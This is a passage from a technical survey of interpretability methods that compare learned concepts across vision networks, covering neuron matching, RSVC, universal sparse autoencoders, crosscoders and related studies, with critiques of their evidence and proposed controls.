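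Some evidence suggests that the default version keeps part of it. In GoogLeNet, stripes remained the highest-scoring of the three zebra concepts after fusion, and maps of where the concept appeared in the image concentrated more on the animal. In MobileNetV2, however, zigzags scored above stripes for zebras both before and after fusion (0.63 against 0.60 after), and fusion made this possibly mistaken ranking look more certain.

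He and colleagues also tested an attack that alters the example pictures of dots so that they resemble stripes at one layer. The TCAV score of dots at that layer rose from 0.52 to 0.96, while the fused score rose only from 0.38 to 0.49. This shows a practical benefit, but not that the layers share a concept, because an average over many layers would resist an attack on one of them whether or not they did.

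On balance, the evidence suggests that GCAV imposes much of the consistency reported for its vectors. A better test would use images where the concept's true effect on each layer is known, like the pairs in *Navigating Neural Space*. Fusion should bring each layer's vector closer to the true direction if it recovers a common concept, but should move some vectors further away if it only evens out the scores.

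## Matching concepts between separately trained networks

Because directions from separately trained networks can't be compared, researchers match neurons or concepts by their activity on the same images.

### Networks that differ only in their seed

Li and colleagues trained four copies of a network very similar to AlexNet on ImageNet, changing only the random initialisation. The four networks had accuracies between 58.65 and 58.84 per cent. Li and colleagues correlated every neuron in one network with every neuron in the same layer of another, over the whole validation set.

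In the first layer, the best-matched neurons had correlations close to 1, while the worst-matched reached only about 0.3. In deeper layers, a much larger share of neurons had no match with a correlation above 0.5.

| Convolutional layer | Neurons with no match above 0.5 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 17% |
| 2 | 37% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 4 | 92% |
| 5 | 75% |

These networks had the same design, training images and task. If 92 per cent of the neurons in a layer can lack a good match under those conditions, a low match rate between a CNN and a ViT is weak evidence about the effect of their architectures.

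Some of the unmatched neurons correspond to a combination of several neurons in the other network. Li and colleagues fitted linear models that predicted each neuron from the other network's neurons, with a penalty that set most weights to zero. In the second layer, an average of 2.5 neurons predicted each neuron almost as well as the full layer did (an error of 0.39, compared with 0.37). In the first layer, an average of 4.7 neurons gave an error of 0.24, compared with 0.17 for the full layer. Clustering the first layer's weights revealed small groups, such as four neurons in each network, that covered about the same subspace along different axes. SAEs with different seeds can similarly divide a subspace in different ways.

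In layers 3 to 5, the predictions were poor even without a penalty, and Li and colleagues could not fully explain why. The fitting procedure may be part of the reason. A penalty cannot improve the best possible fit to the training data, yet a mild one reduced the error in all three layers, from 0.48 to 0.42 in layer 4. The unpenalised models had therefore either overfitted or not finished training, so their poor predictions are weak evidence that the networks learned different features in these layers.

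### Neurons that recur across designs

*Rosetta Neurons* (2023) extended the search to eight networks of different designs. Five were recognition networks (three ResNet-50s and two ViTs), trained variously with labels, with captions (CLIP) or with neither. The methods that used neither were DINO, which trains a network to give consistent outputs for altered views of an image, and MAE, which trains it to fill in hidden patches. The other three were GANs, which generate images from random numbers. The search had four steps.

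1. A GAN generates 1,600 images, and each recognition network processes them.
2. The researchers correlate every neuron in the GAN with every neuron in each recognition network, in any layer, over all images and positions.
3. They keep a pair only if each neuron is among the other's five best matches.
4. If a GAN neuron has a partner in every recognition network, the whole set counts as one match. Sets whose GAN neurons resemble each other are merged into a single concept.

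About 50 concepts typically emerged. For the tench, a fish often held by a person in ImageNet photos, they included the fish, the person's head, hand and shirt, as well as contours, shading and skin tone. A predefined list of labels might have missed the last three.

This procedure matches the recognition networks only through the GAN. If a ResNet neuron and a ViT neuron each correlate at 0.7 with the same GAN neuron, their correlation with each other can be as low as −0.02. The procedure also sets no minimum correlation, so two neurons can match however weak their correlation, and some pairs will always be each other's best match. If the similarities between two networks of equal size were independent random numbers, about half of the neurons would be in such a pair.

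The researchers give an example of a match that may be spurious. One concept seemed to represent a dog's tongue, but the neurons in both StyleGAN-XL and a DINO-trained ResNet were also active where the tongue would be in a picture of a dog with its mouth closed. The neurons may have responded to what usually surrounds a tongue.

Another result suggests that many of the matches are real. The researchers recorded how the matched neurons in a recognition network responded to a photograph of a dog, then searched for an input that would produce the same pattern of activity in the matching neurons of a GAN that generates cats. The GAN produced a cat in the dog's pose, which would be unlikely if most of the matches were accidental.

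A later study added the missing test against chance. Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, matched image-generating transformers with ViTs of up to 5 billion parameters, this time keeping only pairs of neurons that were each other's single best match. Untrained networks had few matches, and the number did not grow systematically with size. In trained networks it grew as

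number of shared neurons = c × (number of neurons)^α

with α between about 0.5 and 0.7. A network with 15 times as many neurons would have roughly four to seven times as many shared ones, so their share of the total would fall by more than half.

Dravid and colleagues explain this by competition for neurons. The most useful features get a neuron mostly to themselves, which makes them easy to match, while each network mixes the less useful ones in its own way. Consistent with this, when a language model rated the coherence of the images activating each neuron, larger CLIP networks had more coherent shared neurons and less coherent unshared ones. If the explanation is right, many unmatched neurons contain concepts that both networks have learned but mixed differently.

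### Shared concepts in video networks

Extracting concepts before matching should reduce the problem of mixed neurons. In *Understanding Video Transformers via Universal Concept Discovery*, Kowal, Dave and colleagues (2024) did this for four video transformers. One tracked objects that pass behind others, one classified actions, one learned without labels, and one learned to match videos with text.

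They grouped each network's activations into connected regions of space and time, then clustered the regions from 30 videos into concepts with convex NMF. To estimate each concept's importance, they removed thousands of random sets of concepts and measured how much performance fell. Removing one concept at a time had little effect, because transformers are robust to small disturbances.

They considered only the most important 15 per cent of concepts in each network. For four concepts, one per network, that cover regions B₁ to B₄ of the videos, the score is

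R = |B₁ ∩ B₂ ∩ B₃ ∩ B₄| / |B₁ ∪ B₂ ∪ B₃ ∪ B₄|

The score is the volume that all four regions share divided by the volume that at least one covers. They found 40 four-way matches, which averaged 17.1 per cent, compared with 0.6 per cent for all possible combinations.

That comparison overstates the evidence because the search kept only matches above 15 per cent, so their average had to exceed 15 per cent. A fair baseline would come from repeating the search on shuffled videos. The overlap is also moderate. If the four regions are equally large, each shares 22 to 45 per cent of its volume with all the others.

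The concepts themselves are more persuasive. Early layers in all four networks divided the video into regions by position, and middle layers tracked objects. All the networks except the object tracker, which was trained on synthetic videos, also had concepts that tracked hands. The network trained without labels had concepts for containers that an object was about to fall into, although it was not trained to identify containers.

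### Predicting one network's concepts from the other

The methods described so far look for what networks have in common. Kondapaneni and colleagues designed RSVC to find differences as well. For two networks and one class, it works as follows.

1. For each network, they select images that it assigns to the class and cut each into 16 patches. They enlarge the patches and record the network's activations in its second-to-last layer.
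2. They factorise each network's activations into ten concepts, with NMF for ResNets and semi-NMF for ViTs.
3. They combine the two sets of images and calculate U₁, the amount of each of network 1's concepts in every patch.
4. They fit a linear regression that predicts U₁ from A₂, the activations of network 2, by choosing the weights W that minimise

   (1/n) ‖A₂W − U₁‖² + λ‖W‖₁

The second term sets many weights to zero, so that the prediction uses few neurons. On new images, the researchers correlate the predicted amounts of each concept with the real ones, and this correlation is the concept's similarity score. They then repeat the process in the other direction.

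They also predicted each network's concepts from its own activations. These scores were much higher than the scores between networks, so the low scores between networks aren't just due to the regression failing in general.

The regression can also recover a concept that the other network's extraction has split, for example by combining separate concepts for a dog's ears and snout. Kondapaneni and colleagues found that the best direct match between concepts usually scored lower than the regression.

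However, a high RSVC score is weaker evidence of similarity than a low score is of difference. A high score means that some combination of network 2's neurons follows the concept, but network 2 may never use that combination, and concept extraction on network 2 might not find it.

### Similarity and importance

A difference between two networks matters more if it involves a concept that affects their decisions. Kondapaneni and colleagues measure each concept's importance with integrated gradients. They increase the amounts of all concepts from zero to their actual values in small steps and average how strongly the class score responds to each concept over these steps.

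A small example shows why the average similarity isn't enough. Suppose network A has ten concepts for telling ambulances from delivery vans. Nine of them, such as wheels and windows, have a similarity of 0.95 with network B. The tenth, a red cross, has a similarity of 0.05. The average is

(9 × 0.95 + 0.05) / 10 = 0.86

which looks like close agreement. But wheels and windows add equally to both class scores, so they can't decide between them. Suppose A chooses "ambulance" if four times the amount of the cross concept exceeds 2. For a picture with a cross amount of 1, the result is 4, and A correctly chooses "ambulance". B has no information about crosses, so the regression can do little better than predict the average amount for every picture, say 0.1. With this value in place of the real one, the result is 0.4 and A chooses "van".

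RSVC includes such a test, which replaces the real amounts of one concept with those predicted from the other network, rebuilds the activations and runs them through the first network's classifier. As a baseline, it does the same with amounts predicted from the first network's own activations. Replacing poorly predicted concepts changed the activations more, as expected, but changed the class scores only if the concepts were important.

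Kondapaneni and colleagues compared four pairs of networks: two ResNets, two ViTs, a ResNet with a ViT, and DINO with MAE. Most concepts had similarities above 0.6. Differences in behaviour came mainly from concepts of medium similarity and medium importance. However, every pair except DINO and MAE also had some important concepts with low or medium similarity, which one network failed to predict in the other.

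| Predicted from | Concept's network | Class | Concept | Predictions too high for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 | Rugby ball | Arms together with the ball | Legs and close-ups of the ball |
| ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 | Volleyball | Players in action at the net | Nets, and balls high in the air |
| Small ViT | Large ViT | Grey whale | Whale lying level at the surface | Whales raising their heads or tails |
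| ResNet-50 | Small ViT | Strawberry | Strawberries among other fruit | Strawberries alone |
| MAE | DINO | Blue jay | Tail | No clear pattern |

The errors are often more informative than the scores. In the rugby example, ResNet-18 appears to represent legs and balls separately, and the regression combines them to approximate a concept for arms holding a ball. But people interpreted these examples and chose them partly because the images were easy to describe, so we can't infer from them how common such differences are.

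The number of differences also depends on the settings. Extracting 20 concepts per class instead of 10 added a disproportionate number of dissimilar ones. A stronger penalty in the regression lowered the scores by removing more neurons from the prediction.

In networks adapted to recognise birds, DINO and MAE concepts had an average similarity of 0.80, while concepts from two DINO versions with different seeds had 0.89. More than half of the shortfall from 1 (0.11 of 0.20) therefore appears even when the pretraining method stays the same. The two DINO versions started from the same pretrained network, so fully independent training runs might differ more.

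### Comparing concepts as regions

RSVC relies on linear directions and linear predictions. In *Beyond Scalars*, Vielhaben, Bareeva and colleagues (2024) do not assume linearity and define a concept as a region of activation space that can have any shape. They wanted to measure alignment concept by concept, whereas earlier measures gave a single number for a pair of layers.

They studied four ViTs of the same size: CLIP, DINO, MAE and one trained on labels. For a quarter of ImageNet's training images, they took one patch representation per image from each layer and reduced its 768 dimensions to 50 or fewer with UMAP, a method designed to keep neighbouring points together. A clustering algorithm then found dense regions, which became the concepts, and classified the remaining points as noise. They scored each patch by how close it was to every concept.

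To compare concept α in one network with concept β in another, they ask whether the two separate the same pairs of patches. If Pᵢ is the closeness of patch i to α, and Qᵢ its closeness to β, the distance is

d(α, β) = average over all pairs i, j of | |Pᵢ − Pⱼ| − |Qᵢ − Qⱼ| |

If patch 1 belongs fully to both concepts and patch 2 to neither, both inner differences are 1 and the pair adds nothing to the distance. If patch 1 instead belongs only to α, the pair adds 1. A similar calculation with all the concepts at once gives an alignment score for the two layers.

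Earlier layers were more similar than later ones in all pairs of networks. DINO and MAE, which both learned without labels or text, were more similar to each other than to CLIP or the supervised ViT. Vielhaben and colleagues then matched the concepts in the sixth layers of DINO and MAE one-to-one. Good matches included concepts for blurriness and zebra stripes, while poor ones included vertical textures and fountain-like or foggy patterns. Nearly all of these are textures or structures, so the comparison provides little evidence about whether the networks share concepts for objects.

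Small distances can be misleading because rare concepts are close to each other by default. Suppose α and β each cover 0.1 per cent of patches and never occur on the same patch. Their distance is still only about 0.004, because almost every pair of patches belongs to neither concept and adds nothing. The overall score can also be high for unrelated groupings. If every patch belongs to exactly one concept, the score equals the Rand index, an older measure of agreement between two groupings, which is 0.98 for two unrelated groupings into 100 equal clusters. These scores are useful for ranking pairs of similar size, but they need a chance baseline to show that a concept is shared.

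The clustering is also somewhat unstable. Two runs on the same late layer had an alignment of around 0.84 for most of the networks, and the clustering treated many points as noise. Missing concepts may lie in regions with too few samples.

Allowing curved regions helped modestly. Vielhaben and colleagues assumed that a layer should be most similar to one of its neighbours and counted how often this was true. For image patches, their method found the expected match in 90 to 100 per cent of layers, depending on the network, compared with 81 to 100 per cent for k-means. The advantage was larger for the CLS token.

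### What a match can establish

A match above chance shows that the same images, or the same parts of images, activate both concepts, but the two concepts may depend on different cues, as in the example of the tongue and its surroundings.

Correlation also doesn't show that both networks use a concept in the same way. Two networks' snow concepts could correlate perfectly even if one network uses snow as evidence for a husky and the other uses it only to recognise ski slopes. RSVC's replacement test doesn't show this either, because it puts the second network's predictions into the first network's classifier and doesn't test the second network's own decisions.

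Matched concepts from two dictionaries of the same network can still affect the output differently. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* tested matched pairs in DINOv2 for a common effect, and a larger share passed at layer 11 than at layer 6. A match in a middle layer was therefore less reliable evidence of a common effect.

A missing match is just as hard to interpret. The other network may lack the concept, or it may have it in another layer, split among several concepts, or rotated within a shared subspace. RSVC's regression can rule out most splits and rotations within one layer, but one-to-one matching and mutual best matches can't.

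### Direct comparisons of CNNs and ViTs

Many studies apply one method to both convolutional networks and transformers without matching the concepts it finds. *SALVE* (2025), for example, trained SAEs on a ResNet-18 and a ViT and found class-specific concepts in both, including concepts for churches and English springer spaniels in the ViT. This is evidence that the method works on both architectures, but it doesn't show whether the same concepts recur in them.

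The *Rosetta Neurons* search matched CNNs with ViTs, although only through a GAN. The result suggests that some concepts recur across both designs, but doesn't show how many. A ResNet-50 has more than 20,000 neurons, and the ones behind 50 concepts are probably a small part of them. The search also required a match in every network, which excludes any concept that even one network lacks.

Among the studies discussed here, only RSVC directly compares the concepts of a CNN and a ViT. Its ResNet-50 and small ViT had similar ImageNet accuracies (79.8 and 81.3 per cent), and most of each network's concepts could be predicted fairly well from the other. The exceptions included the ResNet's barbell concept and the ViT's concept for strawberries among other fruit.

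Kondapaneni and colleagues also compared layers by each concept's best direct match. Similarity was highest in the early layers, decreased with depth and rose slightly at the end. Roughly the first half of the ResNet's layers most resembled the first third of the ViT's. A study that compares layers at the same relative depth could therefore miss matches between the two architectures.

It is unclear how much of the difference comes from architecture. The ViT's name in the public model library indicates that it was trained first on ImageNet-21k, which has about 21,000 categories, and then on the usual 1,000-category set, while the ResNet's name includes only the smaller set. A concept for mixed fruit could easily come from the larger collection. In a separate experiment with two networks of the same architecture, ResNet-18, adding photographs of cars to one network's training images clearly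 increased the number of dissimilar concepts.

The extraction methods also differed. The ResNet's concepts came from NMF on activations averaged over the patch, and the ViT's came from semi-NMF on the CLS token. Kondapaneni and colleagues varied the seed only for bird classifiers, so there is no corresponding figure for two ResNet-50s or two small ViTs trained on ImageNet. The barbell and strawberry concepts are good evidence that these two networks differ, but not that CNNs and ViTs in general differ in this way.

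## Training one dictionary on several networks

Two separate extractions may divide the same material into concepts differently. Joint training avoids this by fitting one set of concepts to several networks at once, so that concept 412, for example, has the same position in every network's code. But the training also pushes the networks' codes to be more alike, which makes it harder to tell how much the networks had in common beforehand.

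### How a universal SAE works

The main example in vision is the universal SAE, which Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*. Each network has its own encoder and dictionary, but all the encoders use the same list of concepts.

1. Pick one network, i, at random.
2. Encode its activations A⁽ⁱ⁾ for a batch of images as a code Z, keeping only the K largest entries for each patch.
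3. Multiply Z by each network's dictionary D⁽ʲ⁾ to reconstruct the activations of every network, including i itself.
4. Add up the errors, Σⱼ ‖A⁽ʲ⁾ − ZD⁽ʲ⁾‖, and adjust encoder i and dictionary i to reduce the total.

Suppose an image patch shows a wheel and DINOv2's dictionary uses concept 412 for wheels. When another network's turn comes, its encoder can reduce the error on DINOv2 by activating concept 412 too. Step 4 leaves the other dictionaries unchanged, so the networks come to use the same concepts mostly through changes to their encoders.

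Thasarathan and colleagues trained a universal SAE with 6,144 concepts on the final layers of DINOv2, SigLIP (which, like CLIP, learned to match images with captions) and a ViT trained on ImageNet labels. They resampled DINOv2's grid so that each patch covered the same part of the image in all three networks, and rescaled the activations to similar sizes.

A code from any of the three networks explained some of the variance in the other two. When the universal SAE reconstructed each network from its own code, it explained 77 per cent of the variance for DINOv2, 61 per cent for SigLIP and 59 per cent for the ViT. Separate SAEs explained about 80, 70 and 70 per cent, so sharing a code lowered the variance explained by about 3 percentage points for DINOv2 and about 10 for each of the others.

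### Crosscoders

The crosscoder, which covers several layers with one set of codes, can also cover several networks. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced it for language models at the AI company Anthropic. It adds up the contributions of all the encoders before it computes a single code:

z = ReLU(Σⱼ a⁽ʲ⁾W⁽ʲ⁾ + b)

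Here a⁽ʲ⁾ is the activation of network or layer j, W⁽ʲ⁾ is its encoder, and ReLU sets negative values to zero.

A universal SAE produces one code per network, so researchers can check whether a concept is active in DINOv2 but not in SigLIP. A crosscoder produces a single code for all the networks, so researchers instead compare the lengths of the concept's directions in the networks' separate dictionaries to find out whether it is shared. If the length is near zero in one network's dictionary, the concept contributes almost nothing to that network's reconstruction.

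Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with a million features on Claude 3 Sonnet and the base model from which Anthropic had fine-tuned it. The features fell into three clear groups, with between four and five thousand specific to each model and the rest shared. Most of the model-specific features were hard to interpret. Nearly all the shared features had similar directions in both models, but for a few thousand the two directions had a low or even negative correlation. This much sharing is unsurprising because one model began as a copy of the other.

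They also trained a crosscoder on all the layers of an 18-layer language model. It achieved a lower loss than separate SAEs with the same total number of features, which suggests that the layers share much of their structure. Many features persisted across several layers while their directions changed considerably, so comparing directions alone would have missed some of this continuity.

*Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry* (2024) applied an early crosscoder for vision to a single CNN, InceptionV1. The crosscoder reconstructed the network's activations for rotated and mirrored versions of an image, so it compared transformations of the input rather than different networks.

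### Two measures of sharing

Thasarathan and colleagues measure how evenly the networks use a concept. A concept fires in a network on a given patch if its activity is above a threshold. If p⁽ⁱ⁾ is the fraction of all firings of a concept that occur in network i, and there are M networks, then

firing entropy = −(1 / log M) Σᵢ p⁽ⁱ⁾ log p⁽ⁱ⁾

These are the values for three networks:

| Shares of the firings | Firing entropy |
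|---|---|
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1 |
| 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 0.63 |
| 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.58 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 0 |

In the second row, the sum is log 2, and dividing by log 3 gives 0.63. The third row has almost the same score, although one network accounts for most of the firings. A score near 0.6 can therefore mean either that two networks share a concept or that one network dominates it.

A value of 1 can mislead too, because firing entropy ignores which images are involved. Suppose a concept fires on 1,000 wheel patches in DINOv2, 1,000 grass patches in SigLIP and 1,000 face patches in the ViT. Its entropy is 1, but the networks have nothing in common except a firing rate. The second measure checks whether they respond to the same patches:

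co-fire proportion in network i = patches where the concept fires in all networks / patches where it fires in network i

In the example, the co-fire proportion is 0. It would be 1 if the concept fired on the same 1,000 patches in all three networks.

A concept's co-fire proportion can differ between networks. If a concept fires on 1,000 patches in DINOv2 and 500 in each of the others, with 400 patches common to all of them, its co-fire proportion is 0.4 in DINOv2 and 0.8 in the others. The numerator is the same for every network, so the difference comes only from how often each network activates the concept.

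### What the three networks have in common

Over 1,000 of the 6,144 concepts had a firing entropy at or near 1. A second group had values around 0.6, and very few were below 0.2. Most concepts are therefore used by more than one network, judging by firing rates alone.

The co-fire proportions are less impressive, averaging 0.266 in DINOv2, 0.344 in SigLIP and 0.326 in the ViT over each network's 1,000 most important concepts (those that contribute most to reconstruction). The top 100 or so had proportions between 0.5 and 0.8, which fits a wider tendency for important concepts to recur.

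Averages of about 0.3 are still far above chance. If a concept fired on 1 per cent of patches in each network, and the networks were unrelated, the expected proportion would be 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.0001. The measure is also strict, because it counts only patches where the concept fires in all three networks. If SigLIP and the ViT each fired on 55 per cent of the patches where DINOv2 did, independently of each other, DINOv2's proportion would be 0.30.

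Thasarathan and colleagues take DINOv2's lower average as a sign that SigLIP and the ViT share more concepts with each other. That may be right, but three-way co-firing can't establish it, because DINOv2 might activate the shared concepts on more patches than the other two do. Co-fire proportions for each pair of networks would be better evidence.

One network's code can reconstruct another's activations even though the networks often activate different concepts. In *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity*, Dhimoila, Picard and colleagues (2026) explain this by distinguishing such reconstruction, or translation, from concept consistency, which means that both networks give the same image the same code. If each SAE reconstructs its own network's activations perfectly and no two codes produce the same activation, each property implies the other. But a dictionary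 with more concepts than dimensions can describe one activation in several ways, as with the wheel and logo atoms in the earlier example.

Dhimoila and colleagues found that training for translation did not reliably produce consistency, or the reverse. Universal SAEs are trained for translation, whereas co-firing tests consistency. Crosscoders guarantee a common code only when they combine the activations of all the networks, and their individual encoders generally failed at translation. The Coupled SAE, which is trained for both properties, equalled or beat universal SAEs and crosscoders on the measures each was designed for.

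### Concepts found in only one network

Concepts with low firing entropy are candidates for what is special about a network. In DINOv2, they included lines that converge towards a vanishing point, scenes viewed at an angle, groups of objects at different depths, and the top faces of boxes. In SigLIP, some responded to both an object and related writing, such as star shapes and the word "star", or musical instruments and printed notes.

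Thasarathan and colleagues attribute the DINOv2 concepts to how the network was trained, which was to produce consistent outputs for different crops of an image and to predict hidden patches. This is plausible because perspective matters more for these tasks than for naming the object in a photograph. But the researchers did not train otherwise identical networks with and without these tasks, so differences in the training images could also be responsible.

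The other networks may have perspective concepts that this dictionary doesn't show. The SAE used only their final layers, and a network trained to classify objects may represent perspective in its middle layers and discard it later. Even in the final layer, a weak concept may not be among the K largest entries. RSVC's regression could help check for such concepts. If SigLIP's activations predicted DINOv2's vanishing-point concept well, SigLIP would contain the information even though the shared code doesn't use it.

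### Coordinated activation maximisation

To compare the cues behind a shared concept, Thasarathan and colleagues generate a separate image for each network that activates the concept as strongly as possible. For concept k and network i, they search for the image x that maximises

activity of k in network i − λR(x)

where R(x) penalises unnatural images and λ sets the strength of the penalty. They call this coordinated activation maximisation, because it maximises the same entry of the shared code in every network.

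For concepts such as curves and crosses, all three networks produced recognisable versions of the pattern, but DINOv2's were noticeably larger. For a concept that responded to brown grass in photographs, some networks' images also contained birds, so those networks may partly rely on the animals that usually stand in the grass. The method is useful for finding such differences, but there are too few published examples to show how common they are.

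### How the training favours shared concepts

Suppose the code for a DINOv2 patch has room for one more active concept. Concept A would reduce the error by 1 unit in each of the three networks, while concept B would reduce it by 2 units in DINOv2 and not at all in the others. An SAE trained only on DINOv2 would use B, but the universal SAE would use A because A reduces the total error by 3 units and B reduces it by 2.

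Thasarathan and colleagues acknowledge that universal training "naturally selects for concepts that are well-represented across all models". The training objective therefore partly determines how many concepts are shared and how few have low entropy. This makes the small number of low-entropy concepts weak evidence that the networks have few concepts of their own.

The objective may also make a concept look shared when only one network has it. It rewards each encoder for predicting the other networks' activations, even if the encoder's own network has no matching concept. Suppose SigLIP has no concept for converging lines but has one for corridors, where such lines are common. Its encoder could lower the total error by activating DINOv2's converging-lines concept whenever SigLIP's activations indicate a corridor. The concept would then fire in both networks on many of the same patches, although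 only DINOv2 represents the lines.

DINOv2, SigLIP and the supervised ViT are all transformers that differ mainly in their training methods and data. The results suggest that some concepts recur despite those differences. They provide no evidence about recurrence between CNNs and transformers, although Thasarathan and colleagues describe the concepts as persisting across architectures.

### Overlap with separately trained SAEs

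Thasarathan and colleagues also compared the universal dictionary with an SAE trained on each network alone. They matched the concepts one-to-one by direction.

| Network | Pairs with a cosine above 0.5 | Average cosine, all concepts | Average cosine, 1,000 most co-firing concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP | 23% | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| DINOv2 | 26% | 0.36 | 0.65 |
| ViT | 38% | 0.41 | 0.52 |
| Random directions | 0% | 0.13 | – |

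The averages for all concepts are published as areas under a curve of the matched similarities, which should come to much the same thing.

Thasarathan and colleagues conclude that universal training finds concepts that may not emerge in separate training. But they did not report how well two separate SAEs with different seeds match each other, so the 38 per cent overlap is hard to interpret. If two SAEs trained on the ViT shared only 40 per cent of their concepts, universal training would have changed almost nothing. If they shared 80 per cent, it would have replaced about half of the concepts that normally recur.

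In other experiments, the stability of TopK SAEs on DINOv2 has ranged from 0.54 to 0.84 depending on the set-up. DINOv2's average of 0.36 is below that range, so universal training probably changed its dictionary. The range is too wide to tell by how much, and it's unclear whether the new concepts would return in a second universal SAE.

The last column of the table is more encouraging, since concepts that often fire in all three networks also tend to turn up in the separate SAEs. Frequency could explain part of this, because a concept that fires often has more chances to co-fire and gives any SAE more examples to learn from. Comparing concepts with similar firing rates would control for this.

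### Forcing the networks to use the same concepts

Nasiri-Sarvi, Rivaz and Hosseini (2025), in *SPARC*, went further and required every network to activate the same concepts. Their method adds up the scores that all the encoders give each of 8,192 concepts and selects the 64 concepts with the highest totals. Each network keeps its own activity values for those 64 and sets the rest to zero. The training objective also rewards codes that can reconstruct the other networks' activations.

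They used DINOv2 and CLIP's image and text encoders. To compare a concept across two encoders, they took the 50 examples that activated it most in each and measured the overlap between the two sets' labels on a scale from 0 to 1. They also counted the concepts that were active at least sometimes in all three encoders.

| Version | Label overlap | Concepts active in all three |
|---|---|---|
| Neither constraint | 0.17 | 85.7% |
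| Cross-reconstruction only | 0.26 | 43.6% |
| Same 64 concepts only | 0.73 | 98.2% |
| Both | 0.80 | 84.4% |
| Universal SAE | 0.22 | 45.3% |

Without either constraint, the objective does not link concept 10 in one encoder to concept 10 in another, so 0.17 is roughly the score for unrelated concepts. Yet 85.7 per cent of these concepts were active in all three encoders, so counting the concepts active in every network is an almost worthless measure of sharing.

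The networks are the same in every row, but the label overlap ranges from 0.17 to 0.80. Most of the increase comes from forcing the encoders to use the same 64 concepts, which may inflate the score. Suppose DINOv2 responds so strongly to buses that its score alone puts a concept among the top 64 for pictures of buses. The same concept can then be active in CLIP only for those pictures, so CLIP's top 50 pictures will also show buses, even if CLIP's own scores for the concept are barely above zero. A fairer test would select the top 64 concepts separately for each trained encoder and then measure the overlap again.

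The universal SAE's low score is weak evidence of how well the original version works, because the version in this comparison explained only 11 per cent of DINOv2's variance from DINOv2's own code, compared with 77 per cent in the original experiment. Training on a text encoder as well as image encoders may have contributed to the difference.

### Adding a CNN

In *Learning a Unified Cross-Model Semantic Dictionary via Gated Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, Zhu and Luo (2026) included a CNN among the networks used for joint training. Their method learns one shared dictionary and a private one for each network. A fixed random projection first gives all activations the same number of dimensions, and a single encoder turns them into codes. A learned gate between 0 and 1 sets how much of each concept's activity goes to the shared dictionary, and the rest goes to the private ones.

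They began with the same three kinds of network as Thasarathan and colleagues, then added ConvNeXt, a CNN. The table shows the average share of variance explained.

| Networks | Shared and private dictionaries | Shared dictionary only |
|---|---|---|
| ViT, SigLIP, DINOv2 | 0.60 | 0.53–0.55 |
| ViT, ConvNeXt, DINOv2 | 0.63 | 0.58–0.59 |
| All four | 0.62 | 0.54–0.55 |

Replacing SigLIP with a CNN, ConvNeXt, did not reduce the share of variance that the shared dictionary could explain. ConvNeXt's private dictionary alone explained 6 per cent of the network's variance, less than any transformer's did in the same runs. DINOv2's explained about 20 per cent, and Zhu and Luo found that its private concepts mostly represented geometric and spatial patterns, much like the DINOv2 concepts in the universal SAE.

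This is some evidence that a CNN fits a common dictionary about as well as another transformer does. But ConvNeXt is an easier test than an older CNN such as ResNet-50 would be, because its designers borrowed many features from transformers. If it was trained on ImageNet labels, as is usual, it also shares more with the supervised ViT than SigLIP does.

The variance explained by the shared dictionary probably overstates how much the networks have in common, because the training objective rewards both reconstruction from the shared dictionary alone and similar codes across networks. One network could still use some "shared" concepts far more than the others do, because each gate has the same value for every network.

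Zhu and Luo tested agreement between networks by taking the shared part of one network's representation of an image and using it to search for the same image among another network's representations. With four networks and about 5,000 images, the right image came first in 3 per cent of searches and was among the first 50 in 21 per cent, compared with 0.02 and 1 per cent by chance. The shared dictionary therefore captures structure common to the networks, but usually not enough to match an image from one network to another.

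### Controls that would help

Training two universal SAEs with different seeds would show which shared concepts recur. Training two separate SAEs on each network would provide the missing comparison for the 23 to 38 per cent overlap. All of these SAEs would need the same dictionary size and sparsity as the original.

Interpreting co-fire proportions requires an upper and a lower baseline. For the upper baseline, researchers could train a universal SAE on three ViTs that differ only in their random initialisation. If the average co-fire proportion were 0.35, the values of 0.27 to 0.34 for DINOv2, SigLIP and the supervised ViT would suggest that their different training had little effect. For the lower baseline, researchers could train the SAE on mismatched activations, with each network shown a different image. Any remaining co-firing would come from the method.

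Training a dictionary jointly on networks with known differences would test whether it can find concepts that aren't shared. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) reports such a test using artificial activations for two models, with 2,048 known concepts, including 51 exclusive to each model. Every type of crosscoder tested learned the exclusive concepts later than the shared ones. A version that reserved some features for each model found more of the exclusive concepts, particularly when the dictionary was small, but it usually also mislabelled more concepts as exclusive. In vision, the CNN trained on birds with pink squares could be used for a similar test.

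Jiralerspong and Bricken also checked exclusive features in real language models without relying on the crosscoder's matching. They trained a linear map from one model's activations to the other's and used it to translate a feature's direction into the second model. They strengthened the feature in both models and had a language model rate how similar the effects were. If the second model didn't show a similar effect, the feature was more likely to be exclusive.

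Researchers could separate the effects of architecture and training by comparing four networks: a ResNet-50 and a ViT trained on ImageNet labels, and a ResNet-50 and a ViT trained with DINO on the same images. If dictionary features co-fired more across the two DINO networks than across the two ViTs, that would suggest training affects concepts more than architecture does.

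## Surveys of many models at once

Two or three networks are too few to tell how common a concept is. If a ResNet and a ViT both have a concept for fur, most other networks might still lack it. By surveying many networks, researchers can estimate how often each concept recurs and test whether recurrence depends on architecture, training or size.

*Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (Mahner, Lam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 162 networks: 99 CNNs, 51 transformers, nine MLP-Mixers (which pass information between image patches without attention) and three hybrids. Some had learned from labels, some from captions and some from images alone.

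### How the survey scores recurrence

The survey compares how networks group the same images, so it doesn't need to match their neurons or directions.

1. Mahner and colleagues run 22,248 photographs through each network and record the activations of its second-to-last layer. The photographs come from THINGS, a collection of everyday objects, with 12 pictures for each of 1,854 kinds of object.
2. For each network, they calculate the similarity of every pair of images as exp(−r²/2σ²), where r is the distance between the two activations. The similarity is 1 for identical activations and close to 0 for distant ones. They choose σ separately for each network.
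3. They factorise the matrix of similarities, S, as S ≈ WWᵀ, where W has a row for each image, 50 columns and no negative values.
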